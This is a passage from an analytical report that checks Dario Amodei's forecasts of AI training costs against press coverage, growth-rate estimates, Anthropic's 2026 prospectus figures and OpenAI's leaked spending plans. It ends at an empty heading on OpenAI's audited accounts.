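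Journalists reported Amodei's forecasts differently. Data Center Dynamics presented his whole answer to Fridman as a discussion of data centre sizes. Marketing AI Institute presented most of it as the cost of a training run, giving a figure of more than $10 billion for 2026 "to train a single model", a phrase Amodei hadn't used.

Press coverage of Amodei's forecasts was most accurate for the Klein interview, perhaps because its numbers were specific. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars* printed the passage in full. Coverage of the Norges Bank podcast was less accurate. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway* read "$100 billion models coming", which presented the upper end of a loose range as the forecast. The article also applied the $100 million figure to GPT-4o, a model Amodei hadn't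 named. ITPro's *$100 billion to build an AI model?* opened by giving the timeframe for the $100 billion figure as "over the next decade", although it later quoted his actual dates.

Stated as claims that someone could check, the forecasts look like this:

| Date | Claim | What the money pays for | How firmly he put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | A model costing over $1 billion appears in 2024, and one costing $10 billion by 2025 | One model | "may" for the second |
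| September 2023 | Several developers have models of about $1 billion in 2024; models cost several billion in 2025 | One model | Confident, with "perhaps" for $10 billion |
| April 2024 | Models costing nearly $1 billion come out by early 2025 | Chip rental for one model | Stated as fact |
| April 2024 | Models approach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026 | Chip rental for one model | "I think" |
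| June 2024 | Training of a model of about $10 billion starts in 2025 | One model | "could" |
| November 2024 | Developers reach a few billion in 2025 and over $10 billion in 2026 | One model or a company's operations | "may" for the second |
| November 2024 | Developers build $100 billion clusters, with the ambition in place by 2027 | Hardware | "probably", then "will happen" |
| January 2025 | Several US companies have millions of chips in 2026 or 2027 | Hardware | "definitely" |

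The two claims from April 2024 are the most useful because they have a definite unit, but the phrase "more towards $5 or $10 billion" makes it unclear whether a $3 billion model at the end of 2026 would fit the forecast. The last claim is the easiest to check, since outsiders can see data centres and count chip sales, but it is also the least directly related to the cost of a model.

Amodei also moved his forecast back by about a year over fifteen months. In August 2023 he said a ten-billion-dollar model might arrive by 2025. In April 2024 he put it in 2025 and 2026, and in November 2024 he said it could come in 2026.

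### How fast costs would have to grow

The 2023 forecasts imply that training costs would grow about tenfold a year, from $100 million to $1 billion and then perhaps $10 billion. Cottier and colleagues put the historical growth rate at two to three times a year. Over two years, costs would rise a hundredfold at the forecast rate, compared with four to nine times at the historical rate.

The range Amodei gave Klein is wide enough to include much slower growth. Costs would have to grow about 15-fold a year to go from $100 million on the day of the interview to $10 billion by the end of 2025, but 4.2-fold a year to reach $5 billion by the end of 2026. If "today's models" meant GPT-4, which was by then a year old, the second case requires only 2.8-fold growth a year, which is well within the range researchers have found.

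By November 2024 most of the disagreement about growth had gone. A rise from $1 billion to $10 billion over two years is 3.2 times a year, between Epoch AI's older rate and its newer one. What remained was a disagreement about how much developers were already spending:

| Starting point | Growth per year | $10 billion reached |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 at $40 million, March 2023 | 2.4 | July 2029 |
| GPT-4 at $40 million, March 2023 | 3.5 | August 2027 |
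| Amodei's $1 billion, November 2024 | 2.4 | July 2027 |
| Amodei's $1 billion, November 2024 | 3.5 | September 2026 |
| A third of that, the low end of his range | 3.5 | August 2027 |

On the slower trend, the most expensive run in November 2024 would have cost about $170 million, a sixth of Amodei's figure. Different definitions of cost could explain the whole gap. Doubling the $170 million converts it from an amortised cost to a typical rental cost, and multiplying the result by 1.2 to 4 to include experiments and failed attempts gives $410 million to $1.4 billion. Amodei and the researchers could therefore both have been right about the end of 2024, although this doesn't establish that he was counting experiments.

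### Why he expected it

Amodei's forecasts rest mainly on the scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as developers train them with more computation and data. His essay illustrates this with invented numbers: a $1 million model solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Because each equal gain in ability requires a model that costs ten times as much, forecasts based on this reasoning tend to rise in multiples of ten.

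Amodei guessed that better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability by a factor of about four each year. He argued that companies spend the entire saving on training smarter models, "limited only by the company's financial resources", so the cost of the newest model rises steeply even as the cost of matching last year's falls steeply. He also wrote that developers had only just begun to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, and that they had spent little on it at first but were working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

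Competition and investment also drive up spending on training. Amodei later said that a developer that stopped training new models would soon lose its customers to rivals, and in 2023 he called the money being invested in the field the biggest factor. He told Klein that to afford such models, a developer would have to be a large company, find a large partner or get help from a government. By June 2024 his own company, Anthropic, had raised a little over $8 billion, less than the cost of one of the models he was forecasting.

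The weak point in the forecasts is the assumption that someone would pay for a bigger training run. Scaling laws can help predict what the run would achieve, but not whether it would be funded. A company will spend $10 billion on a model only if it expects to earn that back or can persuade investors that it will, and Amodei's evidence for this was mostly the recent past. He acknowledged how limited that evidence was, telling Klein that his only grounds for believing in the exponential trend were that its predictions had come true for a few years, and that he expected them to continue "by induction". In its coverage of the Fridman interview, Data Center Dynamics noted that OpenAI and Google were reportedly already finding limits to what extra computing could do.

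### Buying cautiously in 2026

By early 2026 Amodei was explaining why Anthropic did not spend more. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, contrasted the company's $50 billion plan for US infrastructure with the capital spending its largest suppliers and rivals had planned for that year alone: $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet and up to $135 billion at Meta. (The comparison is a little unfair, because Amazon and Alphabet also build for cloud customers, one of which is Anthropic.)

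In the interview *Dario Amodei*, published on 13 February 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why someone who expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years wasn't buying all the computing power he could get. Amodei replied that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how soon it would bring in revenue. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so a company has to commit the money before it knows what it will earn.

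A company that buys too little computing loses some sales, but one that buys too much can go bankrupt. Amodei illustrated this with Anthropic, whose revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the previous two years, to around $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by late 2026 and $1 trillion by late 2027. Anthropic could sign contracts on that basis for $1 trillion of computing a year for five years, but it would go bankrupt if revenue reached only $800 billion. Even fivefold annual growth would bring revenue to only $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of the yearly computing bill.

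Amodei didn't withdraw his earlier forecasts in the interview, and the argument doesn't directly contradict them. It concerns all of Anthropic's computing, including what it uses to serve customers, and the forecasts concerned one model at whichever company spent the most. He even used the old numbers again, in an example of a company that trains a model for $1 billion one year and spends $10 billion on the next. He stressed that the figures were stylised, so they shouldn't count as evidence of what Anthropic spent. (A press report put its research compute for the whole of 2025 at $4.1 billion, so it can't have run a $10 billion training run that year.)

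In January 2025 Amodei held that only a company's finances limited its spending on training. A year later he argued from the same logarithmic curve that, beyond some point, spending more isn't worth it. He imagined a company that pays $100 billion a year for computing and uses half of it for training. Raising the share to 70 per cent would take another $20 billion but multiply the training budget by only 1.4, and the company might do better to spend that money on serving customers or hiring engineers. The two positions are compatible if returns diminish only at very large sums, and Amodei did say he was talking about spending beyond $50 billion a year. A $10 billion model is well below that level, so diminishing returns wouldn't prevent a company from training one.

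The growth rate Amodei gave for the industry's computing capacity is hard to reconcile with the early forecasts. He put capacity at 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, rising about threefold a year, with each gigawatt costing $10 billion to $15 billion a year. If total capacity triples each year while the cost of the largest training run rises tenfold, that run's share of the total more than triples every year and is about eleven times as large after two years. Developers could sustain this only for a short catch-up period, by moving computing from other uses into the largest run. After that, on Amodei's figures, the supply of hardware allows the cost of a model to grow only about threefold a year.

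Within three months, this caution had left Anthropic short of computing. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. Amodei blamed this growth for the shortage, which led Anthropic to form a partnership with Elon Musk. In a Bloomberg interview the next month, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he denied having bought too little "by any reasonable standard" and said that planning for 80-fold growth would have been irrational. He also said that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth "in compute", but that computing might triple or quadruple in a year. The tenfold figure probably refers to demand, since he had said in February that Anthropic's purchases wouldn't cover a full tenfold rise.

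The shortage matters for training budgets because, according to Amodei, a company first decides how much computing to buy, and customer demand then determines how much is left for research. When demand exceeds the plan, "research gets squeezed". If that happened at Anthropic in early 2026, its surge in revenue made a very expensive training run easier to pay for, but also made it harder to find enough chips for at least some months.

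### Figures from other company heads

Few other executives have given both a price and a date for frontier models, and most of those who have were pricing something other than training a single model. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, said in September 2024 that the entry price for "a real frontier model" was around $100 billion. Cloud Wars quotes him as spreading that over four or five years for anyone who wants to compete, and he was talking about data centres of a gigawatt or more. Fortune (2024) quotes him asking what it costs to build a frontier model "over the next three years". In both accounts the figure is the cost of competing for several years, or $20 billion to $33 billion a year. Morales's *Elon Musk and Larry Ellison begged Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* nonetheless reported it as the cost to train coming models and said that it echoed Amodei.

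In December 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, similarly estimated that competing at the frontier would cost hundreds of billions of dollars over five to ten years, according to *Microsoft AI Chief says competing in AI will cost 'hundreds of billions'* (2025). This figure also covers everything a company would have to spend.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said after GPT-4 was trained that it had cost "more than" $100 million. This supports Amodei's starting point, and Altman knew what OpenAI had spent. His figure is higher than both the amortised and the rental estimates that Cottier and colleagues made for GPT-4, so he may have been including some of the work before the final run.

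### The question of motive

All of these people had something to gain from large numbers. Ellison was selling computing power, and Oracle had signed $3 billion of contracts for cloud chips in the quarter he had just reported. Amodei was raising money, and two of his forecasts came in conversations with investors. When it came up in the Norges Bank discussion that Anthropic didn't have enough for a $10 billion model, he said how much it had raised and that it was always interested in getting to the next level of scale. A forecast that models will soon cost $10 billion helps explain why a young company needs so much capital, and it may also discourage competitors.

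In Amodei's defence, he knew what Anthropic was planning and what its suppliers were offering, while outside researchers had to work from the few details that developers let slip. This defence is strongest for models already in training, where an insider knows the budget. It is weaker for rival companies, about which Amodei said "I would guess", and it hardly applies to what boards and investors would decide to pay for two years later.

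Amodei's interests did not always favour a high figure. In the DeepSeek essay he wanted to show that the Chinese company hadn't done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, and the "few $10M's" he gave for Claude 3.5 Sonnet supported that point. The same essay argued for controls on chip exports. His claim that the next generation of AI would need tens of billions of dollars' worth of hardware helped that argument, because a purchase that large is hard to hide from the authorities. In February 2026 he had reason to sound prudent to investors who were worried about overspending. Since there is a possible motive for nearly every number he has given, high or low, motive is a poor guide to which of them are wrong.

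Amodei's dates for the $10 billion model were too early, but his claims about models already in training, though hard to check, aren't obviously wrong. Epoch AI's inputs for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, are consistent with a cost of up to $1.19 billion, though also with far less. If he had simply been inflating the figures, one would expect both kinds of claim to be equally far off. It looks more like he had watched costs rise tenfold and expected the next tenfold rise to come just as quickly, although a salesman's optimism would produce much the same record.

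## What Anthropic's accounts show

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale, which contains the first official accounts that outsiders can compare with Amodei's forecasts. The reported expense covers all of Anthropic's computing rather than any one model. A training run can't cost more than the company's total computing bill for the months it lasts, so the accounts set an upper limit on the cost of training any Anthropic model, including any it never released.

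The ceiling also measures roughly the same kind of cost as Amodei's forecast. He told Ezra Klein that he was counting chip rental, and Anthropic rents almost all of its hardware, so its compute expense reflects the rental prices it actually pays.

### The compute bill

Anthropic spent $2.334 billion on "compute and infrastructure" in the first half of 2025 and $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). On 2 November the company amended the filing to add the third quarter. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, the company spent $9.863 billion in that quarter, more than in the whole first half, and $18.808 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.381 billion in the same months of 2025.

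*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, takes the series back to 2023, when Anthropic spent $433 million. Spending in the third quarter of 2026 works out to $39.5 billion a year, 91 times the 2023 figure. The midpoints of the two periods are a little over three years apart, so spending grew about 4.2-fold a year, consistent with the title, compared with about threefold for OpenAI.

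A training run usually lasts a few months, so quarterly figures are more useful here than half-yearly ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Multiplying these ratios by revenue gives the compute expense for those two quarters, and subtraction gives most of the others.

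| Quarter | Compute expense | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.9 billion | $376 million of revenue × 2.51 |
| Q2 2025 | $1.4 billion | First half less Q1 |
| Q3 2025 | $2.0 billion | Nine months less first half |
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion to $3.4 billion | Assumes spending rose steadily |
| Q1 2026 | $3.4 billion | First half less Q2 |
| Q2 2026 | $5.6 billion | $11.555 billion of revenue × 0.48 |
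| Q3 2026 | $9.9 billion | Reported |

On these figures, Anthropic's compute expense for the whole of 2025 was between $6.4 billion and $7.8 billion.

The figures for 2026 are a little less reliable than full annual accounts because the statements for the nine months to September are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Still, an error large enough to matter for a ten-billion-dollar training run would be extraordinary in a filing of this kind.

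### How much of it went on research

Compute spending covers both research and serving customers, which is why Sacra warns against treating revenue divided by compute as a profit margin. The compute line doesn't appear to include salaries. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) lists $3.15 billion of personnel costs separately for the first half of 2026, which presumably includes the pay of the people who design and run the training.

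Anthropic gives a partial split of its first-half compute bill. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the bill went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. That is over $4.5 billion for research and development and under $3.0 billion for serving customers. If nothing else used much computing, research and development took about $6 billion or more.

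Research and development would normally cover experiments and failed runs as well as final ones, so the split lowers the upper limit on the cost of a single run but doesn't show what any run actually cost.

### The leaked figure for 2025

The most widely quoted figure for Anthropic's training costs in 2025 is $4.1 billion. Epoch AI took it from an article in The Information, a technology news site. The article also included the company's "optimistic" December projections for 2025, which were revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Basu Ray (2026) also cites The Information for the $4.1 billion figure in *Anthropic & Claude*, a private research note on the company's finances.

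Epoch AI treated the $4.1 billion as research compute and worked out the cost of inference from the gross margin in the same article. A margin of 40 per cent on $4.5 billion of revenue leaves $2.7 billion of costs, which Epoch AI assumed were all for computing. Research and inference compute together come to $6.8 billion.

The official accounts largely confirm the leaked figures. Actual revenue in 2025 was $4.585 billion, within 2 per cent of the leaked figure. Subtracting the reported compute spending for the first nine months from the full-year total of $6.8 billion leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter, which is between the amounts for the quarters before and after it.

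The division between research and inference is harder to confirm. Inference took 60 per cent of revenue in 2025 by Epoch AI's numbers, but under 19 per cent in the first half of 2026 by Downing's report. Anthropic may have become more efficient or earned more revenue per chip, but some of the $2.7 billion may also have gone to something other than computing. Epoch AI describes its Anthropic estimates as somewhat speculative. If the $4.1 billion is right, training and experiments took between 53 and 64 per cent of the year's compute.

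Leaked plans for later years went out of date quickly. In April 2026, *the great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion that year on training and running their models. If OpenAI's share was the $50 billion that Greg Brockman gave in testimony, Anthropic's was about $15 billion, and Anthropic had spent more than that by September. Anthropic had also underestimated its revenue. *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show* (Muppidi) described both companies' forecasts of their computing costs through 2028. According to Basu Ray, one internal Anthropic forecast was $2.10 of revenue per dollar of compute by 2028. Anthropic reached $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.72 in the third.

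### The most a single run could have cost

If Anthropic had used every chip it paid for on one training run from 1 July to 30 September 2026, serving no customers and running no experiments, the run would have cost $9.863 billion. A run confined to that quarter, the most expensive on record, therefore couldn't have cost $10 billion.

Customers did use Anthropic's models that summer, of course. A convenient assumption is the half share for training in the example Amodei gave Dwarkesh Patel. He didn't say that this was Anthropic's own share, but the leaked figures for 2025 and Downing's report on 2026 both put research above half, so a half share is if anything slightly low. The calculation is then

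most a run could cost = compute expense for the period × share used for training

which gives $8.945 billion × 0.5 = $4.5 billion for the first half of 2026 and $9.863 billion × 0.5 = $4.9 billion for the third quarter. A share of two-thirds, which is about the least that research took if Anthropic had no third use for its computing, gives $6.0 billion and $6.6 billion.

A longer run has a higher ceiling, because Anthropic could spread its cost over more quarters:

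| Period of the run | Whole compute bill | Half share | Two-thirds share | Part of the whole bill that a $10 billion run would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | $7.8 billion at most | $3.9 billion | $5.2 billion | More than all of it |
| First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | $4.5 billion | $6.0 billion | More than all of it |
| Q3 2026 | $9.9 billion | $4.9 billion | $6.6 billion | More than all of it |
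| Q2 and Q3 2026 | $15.4 billion | $7.7 billion | $10.3 billion | 65 per cent |
| First nine months of 2026 | $18.8 billion | $9.4 billion | $12.5 billion | 53 per cent |

Under the half-share assumption, a $10 billion training run doesn't fit into any period up to the end of September 2026. If two-thirds went to research, the run would barely fit into the second and third quarters combined, and only if Anthropic stopped almost all other research for those six months. That would have been a strange choice, since Anthropic was developing several lines of models at the time.

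The mix of chips makes it even less likely that a single training run used everything Anthropic rents. Anthropic rents Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD, and it spreads its work across them with its own software, as Forlini describes. The chips in a training run must exchange data constantly, so combining different kinds at distant sites would be slow and awkward. The largest suitable cluster Anthropic could rent therefore limits the size of its largest run, and that cluster costs much less than everything the company rents.

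### What the ceiling leaves out

The calculation relies on Anthropic's payments being a fair measure of the computing it received, but Anthropic sometimes paid less than the usual price. SpaceX rents it capacity in the Colossus data centres for $1.25 billion a month, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity was being phased in, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). This discount can't change the result much. Even if Anthropic had paid nothing in those two months, counting them at the full fee would add only $2.5 billion to the second quarter, for a total of $8.1 billion. According to Basu Ray, Anthropic had also announced that the chips at Colossus 1, the first of these sites, would be used to serve subscribers.

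In the third quarter, by contrast, high prices inflated the bill. According to the amended filing, as Rijo quotes it, one of the two main causes of Anthropic's operating loss was $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity on multi-year ones. Anthropic didn't give the premium, but if it was 50 per cent, the same computing would have cost $3.3 billion at long-term prices, and the whole quarter's bill would have been $8.2 billion instead of $9.9 billion. The rise from $5.6 billion the quarter before therefore overstates how much more computing Anthropic had for training.

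A company charges capitalised costs to expenses gradually. If Anthropic bought a $10 billion cluster and wrote it off evenly over five years, a 90-day run on all of it would add only about $500 million to its expenses. The ceiling therefore applies to the rental or amortised cost of a run, not to the purchase price of the machines. Leased data centres could make the figures less clear in future, but Forlini reports that Anthropic began signing the leases for its own sites only around the end of September 2026.

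A company can also capitalise part of its research costs, as OpenAI apparently did in 2024. If Anthropic capitalised the computing for a large training run, its quarterly expense would understate the computing it used, and the ceiling would be too low.

The most important gap in the accounts is the last quarter of 2026, so they include only part of the cost of a run that began in August and was still going in December. If Anthropic's computing bill kept growing fourfold a year, it would be about $14 billion in the fourth quarter and $24 billion for the second half. A ten-billion-dollar run would then need 42 per cent of six months' computing, which is conceivable for a company determined to do it. Sacra's figures for signed contracts point to at least this much spending, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September, or over $17 billion a quarter. By some time in 2027, total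 spending will probably be too high for this kind of argument to rule out a ten-billion-dollar run.

### What a single model probably cost

Anthropic's statements about individual models suggest that this ceiling is well above the real figure. Amodei put the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a "few $10M's". Basu Ray narrows this to between $30 million and $40 million, which is more precise than Amodei's words allow. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Basu Ray cites a TechCrunch report in which the company confirmed a cost in the same range. By Basu Ray's count, these were the only two models for which Anthropic had directly disclosed a training cost as of May 2026.

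These statements suggest roughly how far Anthropic's compute bill exceeds the cost of training one model. If "a few $10M's" means $30 million to $90 million, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 3 to 10 per cent of the compute bill for the quarter in which it came out. The same share of the bill for the third quarter of 2026 would be about $310 million to $940 million. The comparison is crude because much of the training run probably took place in late 2024. The Sonnet models are also mid-sized, so Anthropic's largest model could well have cost more.

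Evidence from other developers leads to similar numbers. If Anthropic used half of its computing for research and, like OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, used 10 to 23 per cent of that half for final runs, then all its final runs in the first nine months of 2026 cost between $0.9 billion and $2.2 billion. Anthropic might have spent most of that on a single run or divided it among half a dozen models. A $1 billion run in 2026 is plausible on these figures, but a $5 billion run would mean that Anthropic worked very differently from the other developers.

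Basu Ray estimates that the final training run alone cost $500 million for Claude Opus 4.6 and $650 million for Opus 4.7. The Opus 4.6 estimate assumes about 250,000 Trainium2 chips and 50,000 TPUs running for 90 days. Electricity accounts for $22.4 million, and most of the rest is a tenth of the chips' purchase price. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company used those chips for that long, and a single run across two different kinds of chip would be unusual. Basu Ray also scaled the estimates to fit the leaked $4.1 billion training total for 2025, so they are not independent of the leak and mainly illustrate how that total could break down. The estimates for the 2025 models, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, add up to $880 million, about a fifth of the total.

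### Amodei's forecasts at his own company

Anthropic's accounts can't refute Amodei's forecasts on their own, but they can show whether his own company did what he expected of the industry.

Anthropic's training costs in 2025 did not reach Dario Amodei's projections. The $10 billion model he thought possible for that year would have cost more than all the computing Anthropic used in 2025. Even the lower figure he gave Ezra Klein, $5 billion, is above the leaked figure of $4.1 billion for all of Anthropic's training and experiments that year.

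His claims about models already in training look less accurate now that the accounts are out, at least for Anthropic. If Anthropic's spending grew at a steady rate between 2023 and 2025, it spent about $1.7 billion on all its compute in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet each cost a few per cent of the nearly $1 billion he quoted to Klein for models due by early 2025. He may have been thinking of a larger Anthropic model that was never released, or of a rival's model.

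Anthropic's accounts nearly rule out a ten-billion-dollar training run in the first nine months of 2026. The company could have afforded a five-billion-dollar run, which would have taken about a third of its computing bill for the second and third quarters, but a run that size is very unlikely given the share of research spending that usually goes to final runs.

The numbers Amodei gave Lex Fridman in November 2024 look much more accurate if he was describing what a company spends on training in a year. If a little over half of Anthropic's estimated compute bill for 2024 went to training, the company spent about the $1 billion he named. The leaked figure of $4.1 billion for 2025 fits his forecast of a few billion. If research's share stayed above half in the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent more than $9 billion on it, so the total for the year will almost certainly pass the $10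 billion he thought possible. The fit in all three years is good evidence that he meant company budgets, and presumably Anthropic's in particular. This reading doesn't make his 2023 statement more accurate, because he spoke plainly then of "a $10 billion model".

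## OpenAI's budgets and what it spent

OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, so it has no prospectus to compare with Anthropic's. But reporters have repeatedly obtained its financial plans since 2024, and in 2026 they obtained its audited accounts for 2024 and 2025, so outsiders can compare what it expected to spend on training with what it spent. The plans also help readers assess Amodei's forecasts, because OpenAI budgeted similar sums for the same years.

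### Two prices for single runs

Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million is still the closest thing to an official cost figure for an OpenAI model. He made it at MIT in April 2023, when asked about speculation that the cost was $100 million, and didn't elaborate, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

The other price comes from a December 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report, which said that a six-month training run can cost roughly half a billion dollars. The report, summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, was about a model code-named Orion that was then behind schedule. OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs, each lasting months, and each time new problems appeared and the results fell short of the researchers' hopes.

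People close to the project described the setbacks to the newspaper, but it based the cost on "public and private estimates" of various aspects of the training. The half-billion figure is an outside estimate, perhaps made with some help from insiders, of what a run of that length can cost rather than an amount from OpenAI's accounts.

Altman later said that Orion was OpenAI's internal name for GPT-4.5, so the *Journal*'s figure can be roughly checked against Epoch AI's input ranges for that model. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour, which multiply to $390 million. The ends of each range are 10th and 90th percentiles. If the three inputs vary independently, there is an 80 per cent chance that the run cost between $205 million and $750 million. The *Journal*'s figure is well inside that range, but both estimates may rest on the same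 public facts about the cluster, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Orion might still count as a billion-dollar model if its cost includes failed attempts. Two runs at $500 million each would total $1 billion, though only one could have been the final run of the released model.

### The leaked plans

The first detailed leak about later years came on 9 October 2024, when The Information published *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026* (Weinberg, 2024). OpenAI expected to spend $10 billion on training in 2026 and another $5 billion on research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*. The Decoder noted that Amodei had predicted a similar sum for the same year, but his prediction, made to Ezra Klein, was for a single model, while OpenAI's $10 billion covered all the company's training that year.

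Later leaks added other years and much larger totals:

| Date | What OpenAI projected | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Training in 2026 | $10 billion |
| October 2024 | Research in 2026 | $5 billion |
| During 2025 | Research compute in 2025 | about $9 billion |
| September 2025 | Computing costs, 2025 to 2030 | over $150 billion |
| February 2026 | Training in 2026 | $32 billion |
| February 2026 | Training in 2027 | about $65 billion |
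| February 2026 | Training through 2030 | nearly $440 billion |
| February 2026 | Training and running models through 2030 | $665 billion |
| July 2026 | Computing and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 | about $856 billion |

The February 2026 figures first appeared in Muppidi and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030*, and The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives the yearly amounts for training. The figures seem to divide all computing into training and inference, so "training" presumably includes what the 2024 plan called research. If so, OpenAI's training budget for 2026 rose from $15 billion to $32 billion in sixteen months.

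The long-range totals are harder to compare. The $150 billion comes from Storyboard18's *OpenAI forecasts $115 billion in spending through 2029* (2025), and the total five months later was more than four times as large. Over the same months, OpenAI raised its forecast of revenue through 2030 by about 27 per cent and its forecast of cash burn (cash spent beyond what comes in) by $111 billion. Those increases probably wouldn't pay for another $500 billion of computing, so the earlier figure must have left something out.

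OpenAI told investors in February that its compute target was around $600 billion by 2030. The figure in its July presentation was $856 billion, but Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that this also included infrastructure. Part of the 43 per cent rise may therefore come from counting a broader category of spending.

### Cash burn as a substitute

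News reports more often give OpenAI's cash burn than its training budget. Leaked forecasts of its 2026 cash burn rose from about $8 billion in early 2025 to $17 billion that September and $25 billion in February 2026. On 1 December 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put the figure at $45 billion, after spending accelerated in the second half of the year. The forecast for 2028 rose even more. The September 2025 revision raised it from $11 billion to $47 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*, and it later reached $85 billion.

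These figures show how poorly OpenAI has predicted its own finances, but they are a bad guide to training costs. In February OpenAI expected to burn $57 billion in 2027. By December it expected to burn only $40 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*. Over the same period, its revenue forecast for 2027 rose from around $62 billion to about $105 billion. Adding burn to revenue gives a crude measure of planned spending, which rose from $119 billion to $145 billion even though expected burn fell.

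Between May and July 2026, OpenAI lowered its projected cash burn for 2026 to 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion, even though its compute projection was far above February's target. Stan explains that partners finance much of the construction, so those costs don't show up in OpenAI's cash flow at the time.

OpenAI also prepared many of these documents for investors or suppliers it wanted to make deals with. It gave its 2024 projections to investors, it was negotiating a funding round of over $100 billion when the February figures leaked, and it made the July presentation for a computing deal. Suppliers may be reassured by a large compute budget, and investors by a low cash burn. The numbers could still be accurate, but a plan for 2030 is easy to revise, and OpenAI has revised its plans about twice a year.

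### How Epoch AI divided up 2024

Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's computing in 2024 comes to $6.8 billion: $3 billion for training, $2 billion for research and $1.8 billion for inference. Nearly three-quarters of the total therefore went on developing models. (The inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.)

The $2 billion for research is partly a guess. OpenAI was spreading this cost over several years and recorded $1 billion of expense in 2024. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which makes the actual spending $2 billion. If it was spread over three years, the actual spending would be $3 billion, and total research compute would be $6 billion instead of $5 billion.

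To find out how much of this went into released models, Epoch AI listed the models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025 and estimated the cost of each final run. It had evidence about the cluster for GPT-4.5. For the others it estimated training compute and converted that into dollars with standard assumptions. The third column below does the conversion with 40 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour for an H100:

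| Model | Range of training compute | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, the main ChatGPT model of the time | 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ operations | $14 million to $70 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 × 10²⁴ to 1 × 10²⁵ operations | $1.4 million to $14 million |
| Sora Turbo, a video generator | 1 × 10²⁴ to 1 × 10²⁶ operations | $1.4 million to $140 million |
| The first reasoning models (o1, o3 and variants) | 1 to 30 per cent of the models they build on | under $25 million |
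| Updates of GPT-4o and other models | 1 to 100 per cent of GPT-4o | under $70 million |

GPT-4.5 cost several times as much as all of these models combined, if each model's cost is near the middle of its range. Epoch AI's total for final runs was about $500 million, and Denain and Wu put the share of research compute more precisely at 9.6 per cent.

The estimate is less precise than its decimal place suggests. Even if every model cost as much as the top of its range, including $1.19 billion for GPT-4.5, the total would be about $1.5 billion, or 30 per cent of research compute. Denain and Wu's estimate for MiniMax gives a more realistic idea of the error. They put the share there, excluding video models, at 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. If the uncertainty for OpenAI is proportionally as wide, its share was between 5 and 18 per cent.

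These are shares of spending. Final runs probably accounted for a larger share of arithmetic operations, because a dollar spent on a final run tends to buy more computation than one spent on experiments. During experiments, chips sit idle while engineers fix bugs, restart failed jobs or decide what to try next, but during a final run the chips stay busy.

None of this changes the main result. OpenAI spent billions of dollars a year on training and research, although probably no model it released cost a billion dollars to train. GPT-4o, which hundreds of millions of people used, may have taken about one per cent of the year's research compute. Some of the other 90 per cent must have gone into large runs that disappointed, such as the earlier attempt at Orion. Epoch AI's method counts those runs as research because they didn't directly produce a released model.

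### The audited accounts

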